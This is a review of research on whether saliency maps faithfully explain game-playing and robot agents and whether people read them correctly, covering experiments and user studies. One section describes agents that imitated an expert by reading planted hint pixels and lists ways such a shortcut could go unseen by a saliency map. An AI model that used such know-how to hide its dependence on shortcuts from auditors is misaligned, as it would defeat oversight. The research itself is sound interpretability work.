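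Atrey and colleagues are most critical of claims that no experiment could refute. They cite Zahavy and colleagues' statement that a Seaquest agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Misunderstanding is hard to test for, but researchers could test a narrower claim, such as that the agent responds the same way to a diver and an enemy in the same position. Atrey and colleagues suspect that much of the explanation comes from the researchers themselves. People learn a game by identifying objects and working out what causes what, and they expect the bright areas of a saliency map to correspond to the same objects and plans. If so, knowing a game well could make it easier to invent a wrong explanation.

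Checking a claim may take little work, as the three claims with further support show. In one case, the researchers suspected that a Seaquest agent had not learned to surface when its oxygen ran low. They ran the agent several times and found that it usually died of suffocation, not collisions. In another, object saliency suggested that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so the researchers placed an extra pellet beside its usual route. The agent went past without eating it. In the third, the researchers inverted the formation of alien ships in Space Invaders, and the agent kept shooting from its usual side and failed to clear them.

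Some of the untested claims in the survey may be true. The claims are also not independent, since 17 of the 46 come from a single paper, *Learn to Interpret Atari Agents*. Without that paper, still only 3 of 29 claims (about 10%) had further support.

### Turning a picture into a testable claim

Atrey and colleagues propose a template for stating such claims:

{concepts X} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}

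Applied to the Breakout tunnel, the template gives the claim that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, and as a result it moves the paddle to hit the ball towards it. The template separates what the map shows from two inferences, one about the network and one about its behaviour, either of which can be wrong even if the other is right.

The researchers then tested the claim by changing the game's state instead of the pixels. A blur produces a screen that the game could never display, whereas shifting all the bricks in Breakout sideways produces a valid screen that still contains a tunnel. A network that recognises tunnels in general should treat this screen much as before. The change must not alter too much else. For example, moving the player also changes its distance from every enemy. The researchers used Toybox, a set of reimplemented Atari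 games in which they could set the position of every object, and trained agents for Breakout and Amidar. They produced Jacobian, perturbation and object saliency maps for each test.

One experiment in Breakout shifted the bricks sideways and measured the saliency around the tunnel through them. Saliency weakened when the tunnel moved left and strengthened when it moved right. The paddle was on the right, which might have explained the difference, but the pattern still did not follow the tunnel when the ball and paddle were moved to the far left. Saliency depended heavily on the tunnel's position, which contradicts the idea that the agent recognises and aims at tunnels in general. The agent could still have learned to aim at tunnels in the places where it usually digs them. Because the experiment did not measure where the agent sent the ball, it is better evidence about the saliency map than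 about the agent's aim.

Amidar resembles Pac-Man, with a player who has to cover every passage while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player, which suggested that the agent used it as a guide for following familiar routes. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways:

- resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps;
- changing it to a random number every 5 to 20 steps;
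- fixing it for the whole game;
- starting it at 3,000 and counting down.

Over 1,000 steps and 50 samples, all four changes affected the reward the agent collected, typically because it died early. Yet the saliency of the score stayed close to its original pattern. For object saliency, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, so saliency accounted for at most about 8% of the variation in reward. (The main text describes only one of the four correlations as statistically significant, whereas the appendix gives very small p-values for three.)

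The map was partly right in this case, since altering the score changed how well the agent played. But the map could not show how the agent used the score, and it looked much the same whether the agent played well or badly. A researcher could have correctly inferred from it that the score affected the network, but could only have guessed at a particular strategy.

The third test concerned enemies in Amidar, which seemed more salient when they were close to the player. Atrey and colleagues wanted to know whether this showed that the agent had learned to spot nearby enemies and avoid them. They recorded 1,000 frames and compared each enemy's distance from the player with its object saliency. They report no correlation, but one of the five enemies had a correlation of −0.28 with a very small p-value, meaning that it was somewhat more salient when it was closer. With perturbation saliency, all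 five correlations were negative, from −0.19 to −0.32. Nearby enemies therefore tended to be brighter on those maps, though distance accounted for only 4% to 10% of the variation.

The researchers then moved salient enemies closer to the player or farther away. Distance had almost no correlation with object saliency (−0.06 to 0.04). With perturbation saliency, one enemy showed a weak correlation in the expected direction (−0.13) and the other four showed no significant correlation. So distance itself seems to have had little effect on saliency, and something else that varied during play probably explains the pattern in the recorded frames. This experiment also tested only the maps, so the agent may still have been good at avoiding enemies.

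Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are an exploratory tool, not an explanatory one. A map can suggest what the agent might depend on, but establishing an explanation takes other evidence. Their experiments support this conclusion, since three plausible readings of saliency maps failed, in whole or in part, when tested. However, the experiments cover only two games, and the researchers describe their choice of agent as arbitrary, so the results cannot show how often such explanations are wrong in general.

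### Finding agents that cheat

Greydanus and colleagues have good evidence that saliency maps can expose a serious fault. They used an expert agent's most probable action to set the brightness of a few "hint pixels" at the top of each frame, then trained other agents to imitate the expert. An agent could imitate the expert just by reading the hints. Control agents trained in the same way but with random hints, so they had to learn from the game itself.

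After three million frames of training, all the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play. The saliency maps showed a clear difference in all three games. The agents with useful hints depended on the hint pixels, while the controls responded to the game. Someone who judged the agents only by their scores or by videos would have missed that the agents with useful hints would fail as soon as the hints disappeared.

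This does not contradict Atrey and colleagues, who criticise much stronger conclusions. The claim here is only about which pixels affect the output, which is what a perturbation map measures, and it involves no inference about plans or concepts. The conditions were also ideal. The hints occupied a small, fixed area that had no role in the game, and blurring them destroyed the information they carried. The researchers knew where to look, and the control agents' maps showed them what to expect from a sound agent.

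A saliency map could easily miss a similar fault under other conditions:

- If the same hints appeared at both the top and the bottom of the screen, the agent could read one set while the other was blurred, and neither might stand out.
- If the hint were the overall brightness of the background, blurring small patches would hardly change it.
- If the agent had memorised a sequence of moves, there might be no revealing pixels in the current frame.
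- If the hint were a slight change in the colour of the ball, the ball would be salient, and everyone would expect that.

In the last case, the map would probably reassure people who should be worried. To find such a hint, someone would have to change the ball's colour but not its position.

Saliency maps can also be useful when nobody has planted a fault. Greydanus and colleagues studied Ms. Pac-Man agents that never reached human performance, and the maps suggested that several of them tracked the corridors instead of the ghosts. This led the researchers to inspect the rewards, and they found that being caught by a ghost earned zero, so it carried no direct penalty. They did not retrain the agents with a penalty to confirm that this was the cause. Still, they had used the maps to find something they could check without them, which is the kind of use Atrey and colleagues recommend.

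### Measuring whether a map is faithful

A map is *faithful* if the parts it marks are the ones that influence the agent. A person can still explain a faithful map incorrectly, as the Amidar score example shows, but an unfaithful map gives them no sound basis for an explanation.

*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual test of a saliency map's faithfulness. Researchers remove the features that the map marks as critical and measure how far the agent's performance falls. They can also remove the features it marks as unimportant, which should make little difference. If two methods each select 100 pixels, the one whose pixels cause the larger fall is more faithful. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, warns that the size of the altered areas and what replaces them can affect the results of such tests. It also summarises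 earlier work on image classifiers showing that people cannot judge a saliency map's faithfulness just by looking at it.

Such measurement has been uncommon for game-playing agents. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that researchers have used saliency on these agents mainly for exploratory work, with little systematic analysis. Some of the most detailed recent tests concern vision-language-action models, robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements.

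Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested one such policy, π0.5. Their method blurs a random selection of image patches 100 times and scores each patch by how much the robot's intended movement changes when that patch is among those blurred. Because it blurs several patches together, it may detect two that can substitute for each other. In 1,000 episodes, they altered irrelevant parts of the image in three ways and checked whether the map changed more when the robot's actions changed more. The correlations were between 0.64 and 0.78 for their method, compared with 0.49 to 0.64 for attention maps. This test somewhat favours their method, which calculates saliency from changes in the action.

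They also measured what share of the most salient area lay on things irrelevant to the task, such as walls, reflections and stray objects. Across 41 simulated tasks, the robot succeeded less often where this share was higher, with a correlation of −0.77. This was the strongest of five correlations they obtained by varying how much of the map counted as most salient. The link between saliency and performance was still much closer than the one Atrey and colleagues found in Amidar. But some tasks involved unfamiliar objects, which could both scatter the saliency and make the robot fail. The method takes about five seconds per decision, compared with 0.08 seconds for the policy alone, so it suits later analysis better than live monitoring. The researchers warn against treating the scores as guarantees.

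Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, compared where robot policies direct their attention with what they need to succeed. In one task, the instruction was to turn on a stove and put a moka pot on it. The attention of π0.5 moved from the stove to the pot as the task progressed, which matches the instruction but does not establish that the robot was following it. When the researchers replaced the target object in the instructions for such tasks, the change often failed to redirect the robot. One substitution, from "moka pot" to "frypan", cut the success rate from 75% to 30%, while others had limited effect. The policies seem to depend partly on the familiar scene, regardless of the instruction.

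In a second policy, OpenVLA, the strongest attention was on the robot or the task's objects in 96% of steps. Masking the target object in the image lowered the policy's success rate by 48 percentage points, while masking the robot lowered it by 69. Masking the background also reduced success for every policy tested, so a policy can depend on the surroundings even when its map is concentrated on the objects.

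Each of these maps explains a single decision, but a robot's task consists of many. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) points out that earlier methods do not measure how an input's effect carries through later states to final success. A region might barely affect each movement but still cause a failure as small errors add up. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) partly addresses this by scoring changes in an agent's planned path. The method blurs parts of the image, deletes words from the instruction or replaces them with their opposites, and measures how far the new path departs from the old one in position and direction. This score is easier to interpret than one based on raw outputs, because it is large only if the agent would move differently.

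For agents that act through text, the counterpart of a bright patch is an earlier message or step. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) presents a benchmark in which a language model reads the record of an agent's work and has to find the step that committed the agent to a particular action. Every question has exactly one correct source, which makes answers easy to score but also makes the task resemble the search for hint pixels, where there is a single cue in a definite place. Outside the benchmark, an agent might delete a file because of two messages that would each have been harmless alone.

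*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) studies models that answer questions, not agents, but its scoring scheme could also be applied to saliency maps. The scheme compares the information a model reports using with the measured influence of each piece. It separately counts omissions, which leave out something that influenced the answer, and false attributions, which name something that did not. A model that always reports using everything scores 0.50, the same as one that guesses. Under similar scoring, a saliency method could not do well simply by highlighting most of the screen.

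## What non-experts learned from saliency maps in experiments

People can draw the wrong conclusion even from a faithful saliency map. Only an experiment can show whether they do, and most researchers who propose a way of explaining agents never run one. Saulières counted 238 papers on explaining reinforcement-learning agents, of which 55 (23%) included a user study. An earlier survey cited by Towers and colleagues found a similar share, 16 of 74 papers (22%).

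The share is much lower across explainable AI as a whole. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) searched 18,254 papers for terms such as "user experiments" and found 128, or 0.7%, that included any evaluation with people. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because a keyword search misses papers that describe their participants in other words. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) found 68 user studies of saliency maps in 52 publications, so researchers have tested these maps more than the low overall share suggests.

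Four experiments published between 2018 and 2021 tested saliency maps of game-playing agents on people who mostly had no training in AI. The maps helped considerably in one experiment, but made little difference on most measures in the other three.

### Choosing the more robust agent

Greydanus and colleagues surveyed 31 students at Oregon State University. They call the students non-experts but don't say how they defined the term, so some may have studied computing. The students watched videos of two Breakout agents, one of which had learned to copy an expert's moves by reading hint pixels at the top of the screen. They answered multiple-choice questions, then watched the same videos with saliency maps and answered again.

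| Which agent has the more robust strategy? | Videos only | Videos with saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| The agent that learned from the game (correct) | 11 students (35.5%) | 18 students (58.1%) |
| The agent that read the hints | 15 students (48.4%) | 8 students (25.8%) |
| Can't tell | 5 students (16.1%) | 5 students (16.1%) |

At first, the students had little basis for choosing because the two agents played almost identically. With the maps, seven more chose correctly, and many wrote that they had changed their minds after seeing one agent attend mainly to "the green dots". But 13 of the 31 (41.9%) still did not choose the right agent, although the flaw was very visible.

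The design makes it hard to say how much of the gain came from the maps. Everyone saw the plain videos first, and no comparison group watched them twice. Some students might have changed their answers on any second viewing, or guessed that a repeated question called for a new answer. The sample is also small, and Greydanus and colleagues report only totals, not how many students switched in each direction. If seven switched to the correct agent and none switched away, chance alone would produce a split that lopsided less than 2% of the time, but if nine switched to it and two switched away, it would do so about 7% of the time.

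Greydanus and colleagues also asked the students what visual information each agent mainly used. Before seeing the maps, 21 students named the ball for the hint-reading agent. Afterwards, 21 named the hint pixels. Only 18 students chose the correct agent, so at least three must have noticed that the other agent relied on the hint pixels without concluding that it was less robust. Greydanus and colleagues don't report whether anyone had told the students what these pixels were. Students who took them for a normal part of the display would have had no reason to object to an agent that used them.

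### Matching a map to a clip

Iyer and colleagues tested 40 people from the University of Pittsburgh, who watched clips of Ms. Pac-Man on a projector and wrote their answers on paper. The researchers used object saliency maps, which shade each object by how much removing it changes the Q-value of the chosen action. They don't report how much the participants knew about AI.

In each of the first task's 20 trials, participants twice watched a five-second clip that ended just after Ms. Pac-Man made a decisive move. They then saw three frames of saliency maps, from before, during and after the decision, and judged whether the maps came from that clip. In half of the trials, the maps came from a different clip in which Ms. Pac-Man was in the same part of the maze but moved differently, so that her location alone would not reveal the answer.

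Participants were right 61.0% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy rose from 56.5% in the first ten trials to 65.5% in the last ten, so people seem to have improved with practice despite having only two training trials.

Iyer and colleagues also report an area under the curve of 0.81, which describes the whole group rather than a typical participant. They treated the 40 participants as a single classifier and used the percentage who answered "match" as its score for each trial. An area of 0.81 means that in a random pair of one matching and one non-matching trial, the matching trial has the higher percentage about 81% of the time. Pooling many weak judgements can produce a strong one, but this doesn't help someone who reads a saliency map alone. If 40 people were each right 61% of the time and made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right about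 92% of the time.

### Why matching is easier than explaining

A person can match a map to a clip without understanding what the map means. The shaded objects are in the same places as the objects on the screen, so comparing their positions is enough. For example, a participant might think dark shading marks objects the agent is trying to avoid, when it actually marks objects the agent is trying to reach. They could match maps to clips as well as anyone else, but would explain a move towards the pellets as an escape from something.

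When participants judged that a map matched, they also had to explain why Ms. Pac-Man had moved as she did. The researchers planned to measure how well these explanations agreed with the maps but published no scores. Agreement would also have been a limited test, because a participant who mentioned every dark object would agree with the map whether or not the explanation was true of the agent.

In each of the prediction task's ten trials, participants watched a new clip that stopped just before a decisive move. Half of them then saw three screenshots from the end of the clip, and the other half saw the corresponding saliency maps. Both groups then predicted which way Ms. Pac-Man would go. The group with saliency maps was right 58.0% of the time and the group with screenshots 56.5%. The difference was not statistically significant, and the spread of scores suggests that the true effect of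 the maps could be anything from a loss of about 6 percentage points to a gain of about 9.

The experiment compared saliency maps alone with screenshots alone. The maps showed which objects mattered, but they did not show the walls or make clear what each object was. Iyer and colleagues take the equal scores as a sign that the two kinds of image contain different useful information. The individual trials give this some support, since the saliency group did significantly better in two and the screenshot group in one.

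In one of these trials, Ms. Pac-Man could turn left towards a cherry or continue down towards ordinary pellets. Three quarters of the screenshot group predicted that she would turn left, and all but one of their explanations mentioned the cherry. In the saliency group, 60% correctly predicted that she would go down, because the pellets below were dark on the map. Most people with screenshots had assumed that the agent would play as a human would, and many of those who saw the map avoided this mistake. The example suggests that saliency maps are most helpful when an agent has unusual preferences, but the researchers chose it after seeing the results.

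### Adding reward bars

A saliency map can show that an enemy fort affects a Q-value without showing what the agent expects to gain or lose by attacking it. *Reward bars* show this by splitting the Q-value into parts, one for each type of reward c:

Q(s, a) = Σ Qc(s, a), summed over the reward types

For example, an agent might expect to gain 80 points for damaging a large enemy fort but lose 30 for harming its friends. For a small fort, the figures might be 55 and 5. Both attacks have a Q-value of 50, so they would look the same if each action were shown as a single number. The bars show that attacking the large fort is expected to gain more points for damage but lose more for harming friends.

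Anderson and colleagues tested reward bars and saliency maps, together and separately. They published the results in 2019 and gave a fuller account in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020). They had the clearest criterion for a non-expert of the four studies, excluding computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course. Even so, 63 of the 124 participants studied engineering, and 97 had spent at least ten hours playing real-time strategy games, the genre on which the researchers based their much simpler game.

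In this game, the agent controls a tank in the middle of a map with four quadrants. At each decision, it must attack an object in one quadrant. It gains points for damaging enemies and loses points when it or its friends take damage. The agent learned six types of reward, such as damage to enemy forts and the destruction of towns or cities, so the four possible actions produced 24 bars.

The saliency maps covered five properties of the objects, including health, size and whether an object was a friend or an enemy. To compute the maps, the researchers changed one property of one object, for example by turning a friend into an enemy, and measured how much the Q-value changed. They scaled the colours to the highest saliency scores found in 16,855 games, so a bright object was important compared with objects throughout the game, not just with the others on the screen.

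The researchers assigned whole sessions, of one to six people, to one of four conditions: no explanation, saliency maps, reward bars or both. Each session began with a 20-minute tutorial that included three practice decisions. The tutorial compared the bright areas of a saliency map to where the agent's eyeballs land, and described reward bars as a forecast of the points the agent would earn. For each of the 14 decisions that followed, participants predicted which object the agent would attack before seeing what it did and any explanation their condition included. At the end, they described in their own words how the agent worked.

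### Scoring the descriptions

The researchers scored these descriptions as evidence of each person's mental model. A participant earned full marks for four ideas: the agent acts consistently, it tries to maximise its score, it attacks enemies and not friends, and it prefers large, healthy targets. Participants gained a little extra for finer points and lost a little for misconceptions. Two researchers independently scored a fifth of the descriptions, with 90.2% agreement, and one of them scored the rest.

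People who saw both displays scored significantly higher than people who saw neither (p = .005). The published analysis implies an average gap of about 23 points out of 100.

To separate the effects of the two displays, the researchers compared everyone who had seen reward bars with everyone who had not, and found a significant difference (p = .0123). The same comparison for saliency maps gave a marginal result (p = .0858). This second comparison does not isolate the effect of saliency maps, because half of the people who had seen them had also seen reward bars. Those people also had up to four rows of maps, while people in the saliency-only condition had one. The study therefore does not cleanly estimate what an ordinary saliency map adds. In their summary, the researchers state that only the combination of both displays improved significantly on no explanation.

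The scoring may also have favoured people who saw reward bars. A quarter of the marks were for saying that the agent maximises its score, and under the scoring guide, any description in which the agent assigns scores to actions and decides on that basis was enough. The bars show this, and the tutorial had introduced them as predictions of the score. A participant could therefore earn those marks by describing the screen. Such an answer isn't wrong, but it is weaker evidence of understanding than an inference from the agent's behaviour.

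Experience with strategy games mattered mainly for people who didn't see reward bars. Its correlation with the description score was 0.44 among people who saw no explanation and 0.31 among those who saw only saliency maps. The correlation was about zero among those who saw only reward bars and −0.19 among those who saw both displays. Each group had only about 30 people, so these figures are rough. They suggest that reward bars can partly replace knowledge of the game, but that people who saw only saliency maps still had to rely on their own knowledge.

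### What each display helped people notice

Four ideas came up more often among people who had seen a particular display. About half of all participants saw reward bars and about half saw saliency maps, so if a display made no difference, about half of the mentions would come from people who had seen it.

| What participants mentioned | Number of people | How many had seen the display |
|---|---|---|
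| The agent tries to maximise its score | 46 | 36 had seen reward bars |
| It takes future rounds into account | 13 | 9 had seen reward bars |
| It is too worried about harming its friends | 8 | 8 had seen reward bars |
| It behaves differently when it is about to be destroyed | 15 | 10 had seen saliency maps |

The evidence for saliency maps is weak, because a split of at least 10 to 5 in their favour would occur about 15% of the time even if the maps had no effect. The finding that 9 of 13 mentioned future rounds is weak for the same reason.

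The third row is the most informative because it concerns a fault that people could hardly detect by watching the agent. During training, the agent sometimes attacked at random, including its own friends, and its value estimates reflected this risk. After training, the random attacks stopped, but the estimates remained pessimistic. The agent almost never attacked a friend if it had an alternative, yet its reward bars often showed large losses from harm to friends even when it was attacking an enemy. A saliency map could show that friends affected the estimate, but not that the agent predicted harm to them.

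People who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, reported significantly higher mental demand than people who saw only the maps. The group with both displays ran out of time on 17 decisions, compared with 10 in the other three groups combined. Only eight of the 62 people who saw reward bars mentioned the fault, even though the bars were the right display for noticing it.

### Better descriptions without better predictions

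People who described the agent better did not reliably predict its actions better. No display led to the most accurate predictions at every decision, and no group improved over the 14 decisions. At three decisions, people with both displays did worst and people with no explanation did best, which Anderson and colleagues attribute to overload. At one of these decisions, a participant with no explanation correctly predicted that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. A participant with both displays tried to weigh the agent's own health, friend or enemy status and the enemies' health, and predicted the wrong target.

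Almost everyone failed to predict some other decisions. In one, the agent attacked a fort, although most people expected it to deal with an enemy tank that was attacking a friendly city. None of the agent's six reward types covered damage to enemy tanks, so it had little reason to attack one unless no other enemy was available. Only 19 people predicted the attack on the fort, and 13 of them had seen reward bars.

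At another decision, the agent chose a target that was neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies. Everyone who had seen only reward bars predicted the wrong target. A few people with both displays predicted correctly, and one of them reasoned that the agent would protect its own health, which the saliency maps had shown to be important. But no group did better than the 25% expected from guessing.

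The reasons participants gave for their predictions may explain why saliency maps made so little difference. Participants with maps referred to the current state of the game in an average of 11.2 of their 14 answers, compared with 11.6 for those with no explanation. They tried to predict what the next explanation would look like only once on average, while participants with reward bars did so more than three times. Most participants with saliency maps seem to have reasoned about the game much as they would have without them. The researchers note that some may have used the maps without saying so, since a remark about an enemy's size could come from either the map or the screen.

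Prediction was also difficult because participants saw explanations only for earlier decisions, not for the one they were predicting. A saliency map covers a single state, so to benefit from the explanations, participants had to work out a general rule themselves and apply it to a new situation.

### Choosing which moments to show

If people struggle to generalise from single decisions, it matters which decisions they see. A *strategy summary* is a short video of selected moments from an agent's play. In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) tested whether such summaries help people understand Pac-Man agents, and whether adding saliency maps helps further.

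Their program, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, ranks states by how much better the best action is than the next best:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − second-highest Q(s, a)

It then picks the highest-ranked states, skipping any that look too similar to those it has already chosen.

The formula compares only the two highest Q-values, so it can miss important states. If five of six actions have a Q-value of 10 and the sixth has −20, the importance is zero, even though the sixth action would be disastrous. Actions that do the same thing cause a similar problem. The Atari version of Pac-Man has nine actions, and "left" and "up-left" are often interchangeable. When both are good, the top two Q-values are nearly equal and the state looks unimportant, even if turning right would be very bad. Huber and colleagues had earlier compared the best action with the worst. They changed this because their new agents rarely tried some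 actions, which made the lowest Q-values unreliable.

The study used three agents trained with different rewards. One learned from the normal game score, one was rewarded only for eating power pills, and one received an extra penalty when a ghost caught it. Each video showed five moments, with a few steps before and after each, and hid the score. The 133 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, saw one of four kinds of video: random moments or HIGHLIGHTS-DIV moments, each with or without saliency maps, which appeared as green highlighting on the video.

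Nineteen of the participants had taken an AI course or done AI research, so this was not strictly a study of non-experts. All participants played the game and had to pass a quiz on its rules. Those in the saliency conditions also read an explanation of saliency maps and took a quiz on them.

In the first task, participants watched a video of each agent, described its strategy and chose up to three objects that mattered most to it. They gained points for correct objects and could lose points for wrong ones. In the second task, they compared two agents at a time and chose the one they would want to play for them. They earned a small bonus if they picked the agent that scored more.

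| Video | Average score for choosing important objects | Correct choices between agents |
|---|---|---|
| Random moments | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random moments with saliency maps | 0.73 | 65% |
| Important moments | 2.50 | 70% |
| Important moments with saliency maps | 2.55 | 71% |

Without saliency maps, showing important moments significantly improved both the choice of objects (p = .008) and the choice between agents (p = .014). With saliency maps, it again improved the choice of objects, but the difference in the choice between agents was not significant.

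Adding saliency maps produced no significant improvement in either task. The closest to a significant improvement was among people who saw random moments, whose correct choices between agents rose from 54%, close to guessing, to 65% (p = .062). But in the same condition, the score for choosing objects fell by half. Huber and colleagues used a one-sided test for improvement, which gave p = .965; the same test for harm would have given about .035. One such result among several comparisons is not strong evidence of harm, but it is a reason not to assume that an extra display is harmless.

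The written descriptions were slightly better when saliency maps accompanied the important moments (2.13 points compared with 1.50, p = .088). People with maps were more likely to mention that the agent responded mostly to the area around Pac-Man. People who saw important moments were more likely to identify what the agent was trying to achieve. People therefore seem to have learned something true about the agents from the maps, though it contributed little to the answers the researchers scored.

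### Why the highlighting did not help more

Many participants appear to have ignored the highlighting. In the saliency conditions, fewer than a third of the reasons people gave in the first task mentioned it, and even fewer in the second. Some called it unhelpful, and one said the green area was hard to see. Huber and colleagues suspect that saliency maps are harder to follow in video than in the still images used in earlier studies. They had smoothed the changes between frames and let people pause the video, but this was apparently not enough.

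Participants sometimes saw the highlighted area clearly but still drew the wrong conclusion. In pilot tests, an agent's attention was widely spread because it had not yet learned what was important, but some participants thought the agent must be good because it was taking more information into account. A participant in the main study was unsure whether to prefer an agent that "looked" around the board or one that focused on a small area. The map could not settle this, because the answer depends on how agents learn.

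Huber and colleagues argue that saliency maps are harder to interpret for agents than for image classifiers. If a classifier labels a picture "dog" and the map highlights the dog, the reader can check the label against the highlighted object. But when an agent turns left and the map highlights a ghost, the reader still has to work out whether the agent is chasing the ghost, fleeing it or waiting for it to pass, and how this fits into a longer plan.

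The maps were also poor at explaining particular actions. The researchers computed them by tracing the network's output back to the pixels, layer by layer. Their own checks showed that the maps depended on what the network had learned but hardly changed with the action they were meant to explain, so a reader would have found little on a map to show why the agent went left rather than right.

### Why the results differ

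The planted flaw probably explains much of the success in the study by Greydanus and colleagues. Participants were asked which agent was more robust, and the map showed one of them relying on dots that had nothing to do with Breakout. In Huber and colleagues' study, all three agents relied mainly on the area around Pac-Man, even though they had learned from different rewards. Even someone who interpreted every map perfectly could not have learned from the maps alone that one agent was rewarded only for eating power pills.

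The tasks also required different amounts of reasoning. To reject the hint-reading agent, a student had to notice the dots and realise that a good player would not need them. To predict a move in Ms. Pac-Man, a participant had to judge which objects attracted the agent, how strongly each did so and which direction would bring it closer to the best ones. Saliency maps help readers judge which objects attract the agent, but readers must make most of the other judgements themselves.

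The amount of instruction does not account for the differences. Greydanus and colleagues found the largest gain but report no instruction in reading the maps, while Huber and colleagues' participants passed a quiz and gained little. What the instruction covered may matter more. In Anderson and colleagues' study, the comparison with eyeballs explained what a bright area was but not what to infer from it, and encouraged people to think of the agent as a person looking at the screen. Iyer and colleagues believe a clearer tutorial and longer practice would have improved their results, but did not test this.

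The benefit of a saliency map depends on what else the reader can see. The students in Greydanus and colleagues' study had only two nearly identical videos to compare the maps with. In Iyer and colleagues' prediction task, only the control group had screenshots showing the walls and every object. In Huber and colleagues' study, the maps seemed to help people choose between agents only when the video showed random moments. People who saw well-chosen moments may already have had better evidence from the agents' behaviour. In Anderson and colleagues' study, by contrast, people who saw both saliency maps and reward bars gave the best descriptions, but the bars supplied information that neither the maps nor the game screen contained.

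These differences make it risky to generalise from the one clear success. In that experiment, one of the two agents was also always flawed, and that agent had the strange-looking map. Auditors will also encounter sound agents with strange-looking maps, such as one whose network responds to the score display but doesn't need it to play well. None of the four experiments tested whether saliency maps lead people to reject such agents.

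## Whether AI knowledge or confidence predicts correct reading

Most participants in the four saliency experiments had no training in AI, so the results don't show whether trained readers would have done better. Towers and colleagues collected some of the missing information in 2025 by asking their 100 online participants what they already knew about AI and Ms. Pac-Man, and how confident they were in each answer.

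### Naming an agent's goal

Each participant answered 16 questions about the four Ms. Pac-Man agents, whose goals were to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to stay alive, or to lose a life quickly. A question presented one moment of play with an explanation of the agent's decision, and the participant chose the goal that fitted best. The explanations were of four kinds, with four questions on each:

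- a video of what the agent did after a similar moment in its training;
- a forecast of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps, as text and a chart;
- a sentence naming the agent's next action;
- a SARFA saliency map of that action.

In the table, "confident" covers answers that participants marked as confident or very confident. Each row is based on 400 answers.

| Explanation | Correct | Confident answers | Correct when confident | Average rating for understanding (1 to 5) |
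|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 53.0% | 271 | 57% | 3.56 |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 180 | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next action in words | 28.7% | 220 | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 188 | 24% | 3.23 |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time, and 400 guesses would usually be between 21% and 29% correct. People using saliency maps therefore scored about as well as they would have by guessing.

The individual scores give no sign that the near-chance average with saliency maps concealed a few skilled readers. With the maps, 67 of the 100 people got at least one of the four questions right, compared with about 68 expected if everyone had guessed. Five got three or four right, which is also about the number expected from guessing. With the videos, 44 people got three or four right.

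Towers and colleagues also noticed that the most common answer to the saliency questions was wrong for all four goals. For example, people most often thought that the agent trying to lose a life was eating dots (37 of 100 answers). The researchers suggest that people and networks differ on which objects matter for a goal. They may be right, but if people had guessed at random, the most common answer would still have been wrong for all four goals about a third of the time.

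### A map of one move and a goal that takes a whole game

A saliency map of the next action may contain too little information to identify the agent's goal. A highlighted ghost, for instance, could fit several of the four goals, and expertise cannot help a reader choose between goals that would produce the same map.

The results for sentences naming the next action support this explanation. Almost anyone can understand "the agent will move left", yet people who read such sentences were right only 28.7% of the time. Knowing one move seems to help little with this task, whether it is shown in a picture or described in words. The two explanations that covered a longer stretch of play did better.

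Puri and colleagues, who developed SARFA, had warned that explanations of single decisions give no direct insight into an agent's general behaviour. The experiment is thus a fair test of whether someone can find an agent's goal from one saliency map, which a developer might well try to do. But participants never had to say which object had most influenced the move, so the experiment does not show whether people can read the information the map does contain.

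Other features of the study could have lowered all the scores. Some participants wrote that the instructions or explanations had confused them, and the survey had no attention checks once the questions began. The agents also occasionally made moves that did not suit their goals.

### When confidence is informative

Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy only for the videos. People were right 31% of the time when unconfident, 49% when neutral, 56% when confident and 60% when very confident. (Only five answers were marked "very unconfident", too few to give a reliable accuracy rate.) With saliency maps, accuracy was 17.5% for unconfident and very unconfident answers together, 25% for neutral ones and 24% for confident and very confident ones. Confident readings of these maps were therefore no more accurate than picking goals at random.

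Towers and colleagues conclude that people were often highly overconfident. Strictly speaking, a five-point scale cannot measure this, because "confident" does not stand for any particular chance of being right, and someone might use it to mean "surer than I was about the last one". If people gave a percentage instead, it could be compared directly with their accuracy. Still, participants chose "confident" or higher for 47% of the saliency questions, which is hard to justify under any meaning of the word when their answers were no better than guesses.

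The ratings of whole explanations were no better at predicting accuracy. People rated their understanding almost as highly for the sentence naming the next action as for the video, but they were 24 percentage points less accurate with the sentence. They rated the reward forecast lowest, but it produced the second-highest accuracy. This is probably because people rated how easily they could follow an explanation rather than how much it told them about the goal.

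### What an R² of 0.221 means

To find out whether background mattered, Towers and colleagues used linear regression to predict each person's overall accuracy from five characteristics: prior knowledge of AI, or of Ms. Pac-Man, age, gender and education. The result was an R² of 0.221, where

R² = 1 − (squared errors of the predictions) / (squared differences from the average score)

The model therefore accounted for 22% of the variation in accuracy. The researchers conclude from this that no characteristic predicted performance, but R² cannot show that, because it measures how much all the characteristics explain together. One of them could have a real effect while explaining little of the variation. The researchers also checked that the characteristics did not overlap too much, but this does not test whether any of them predicts accuracy.

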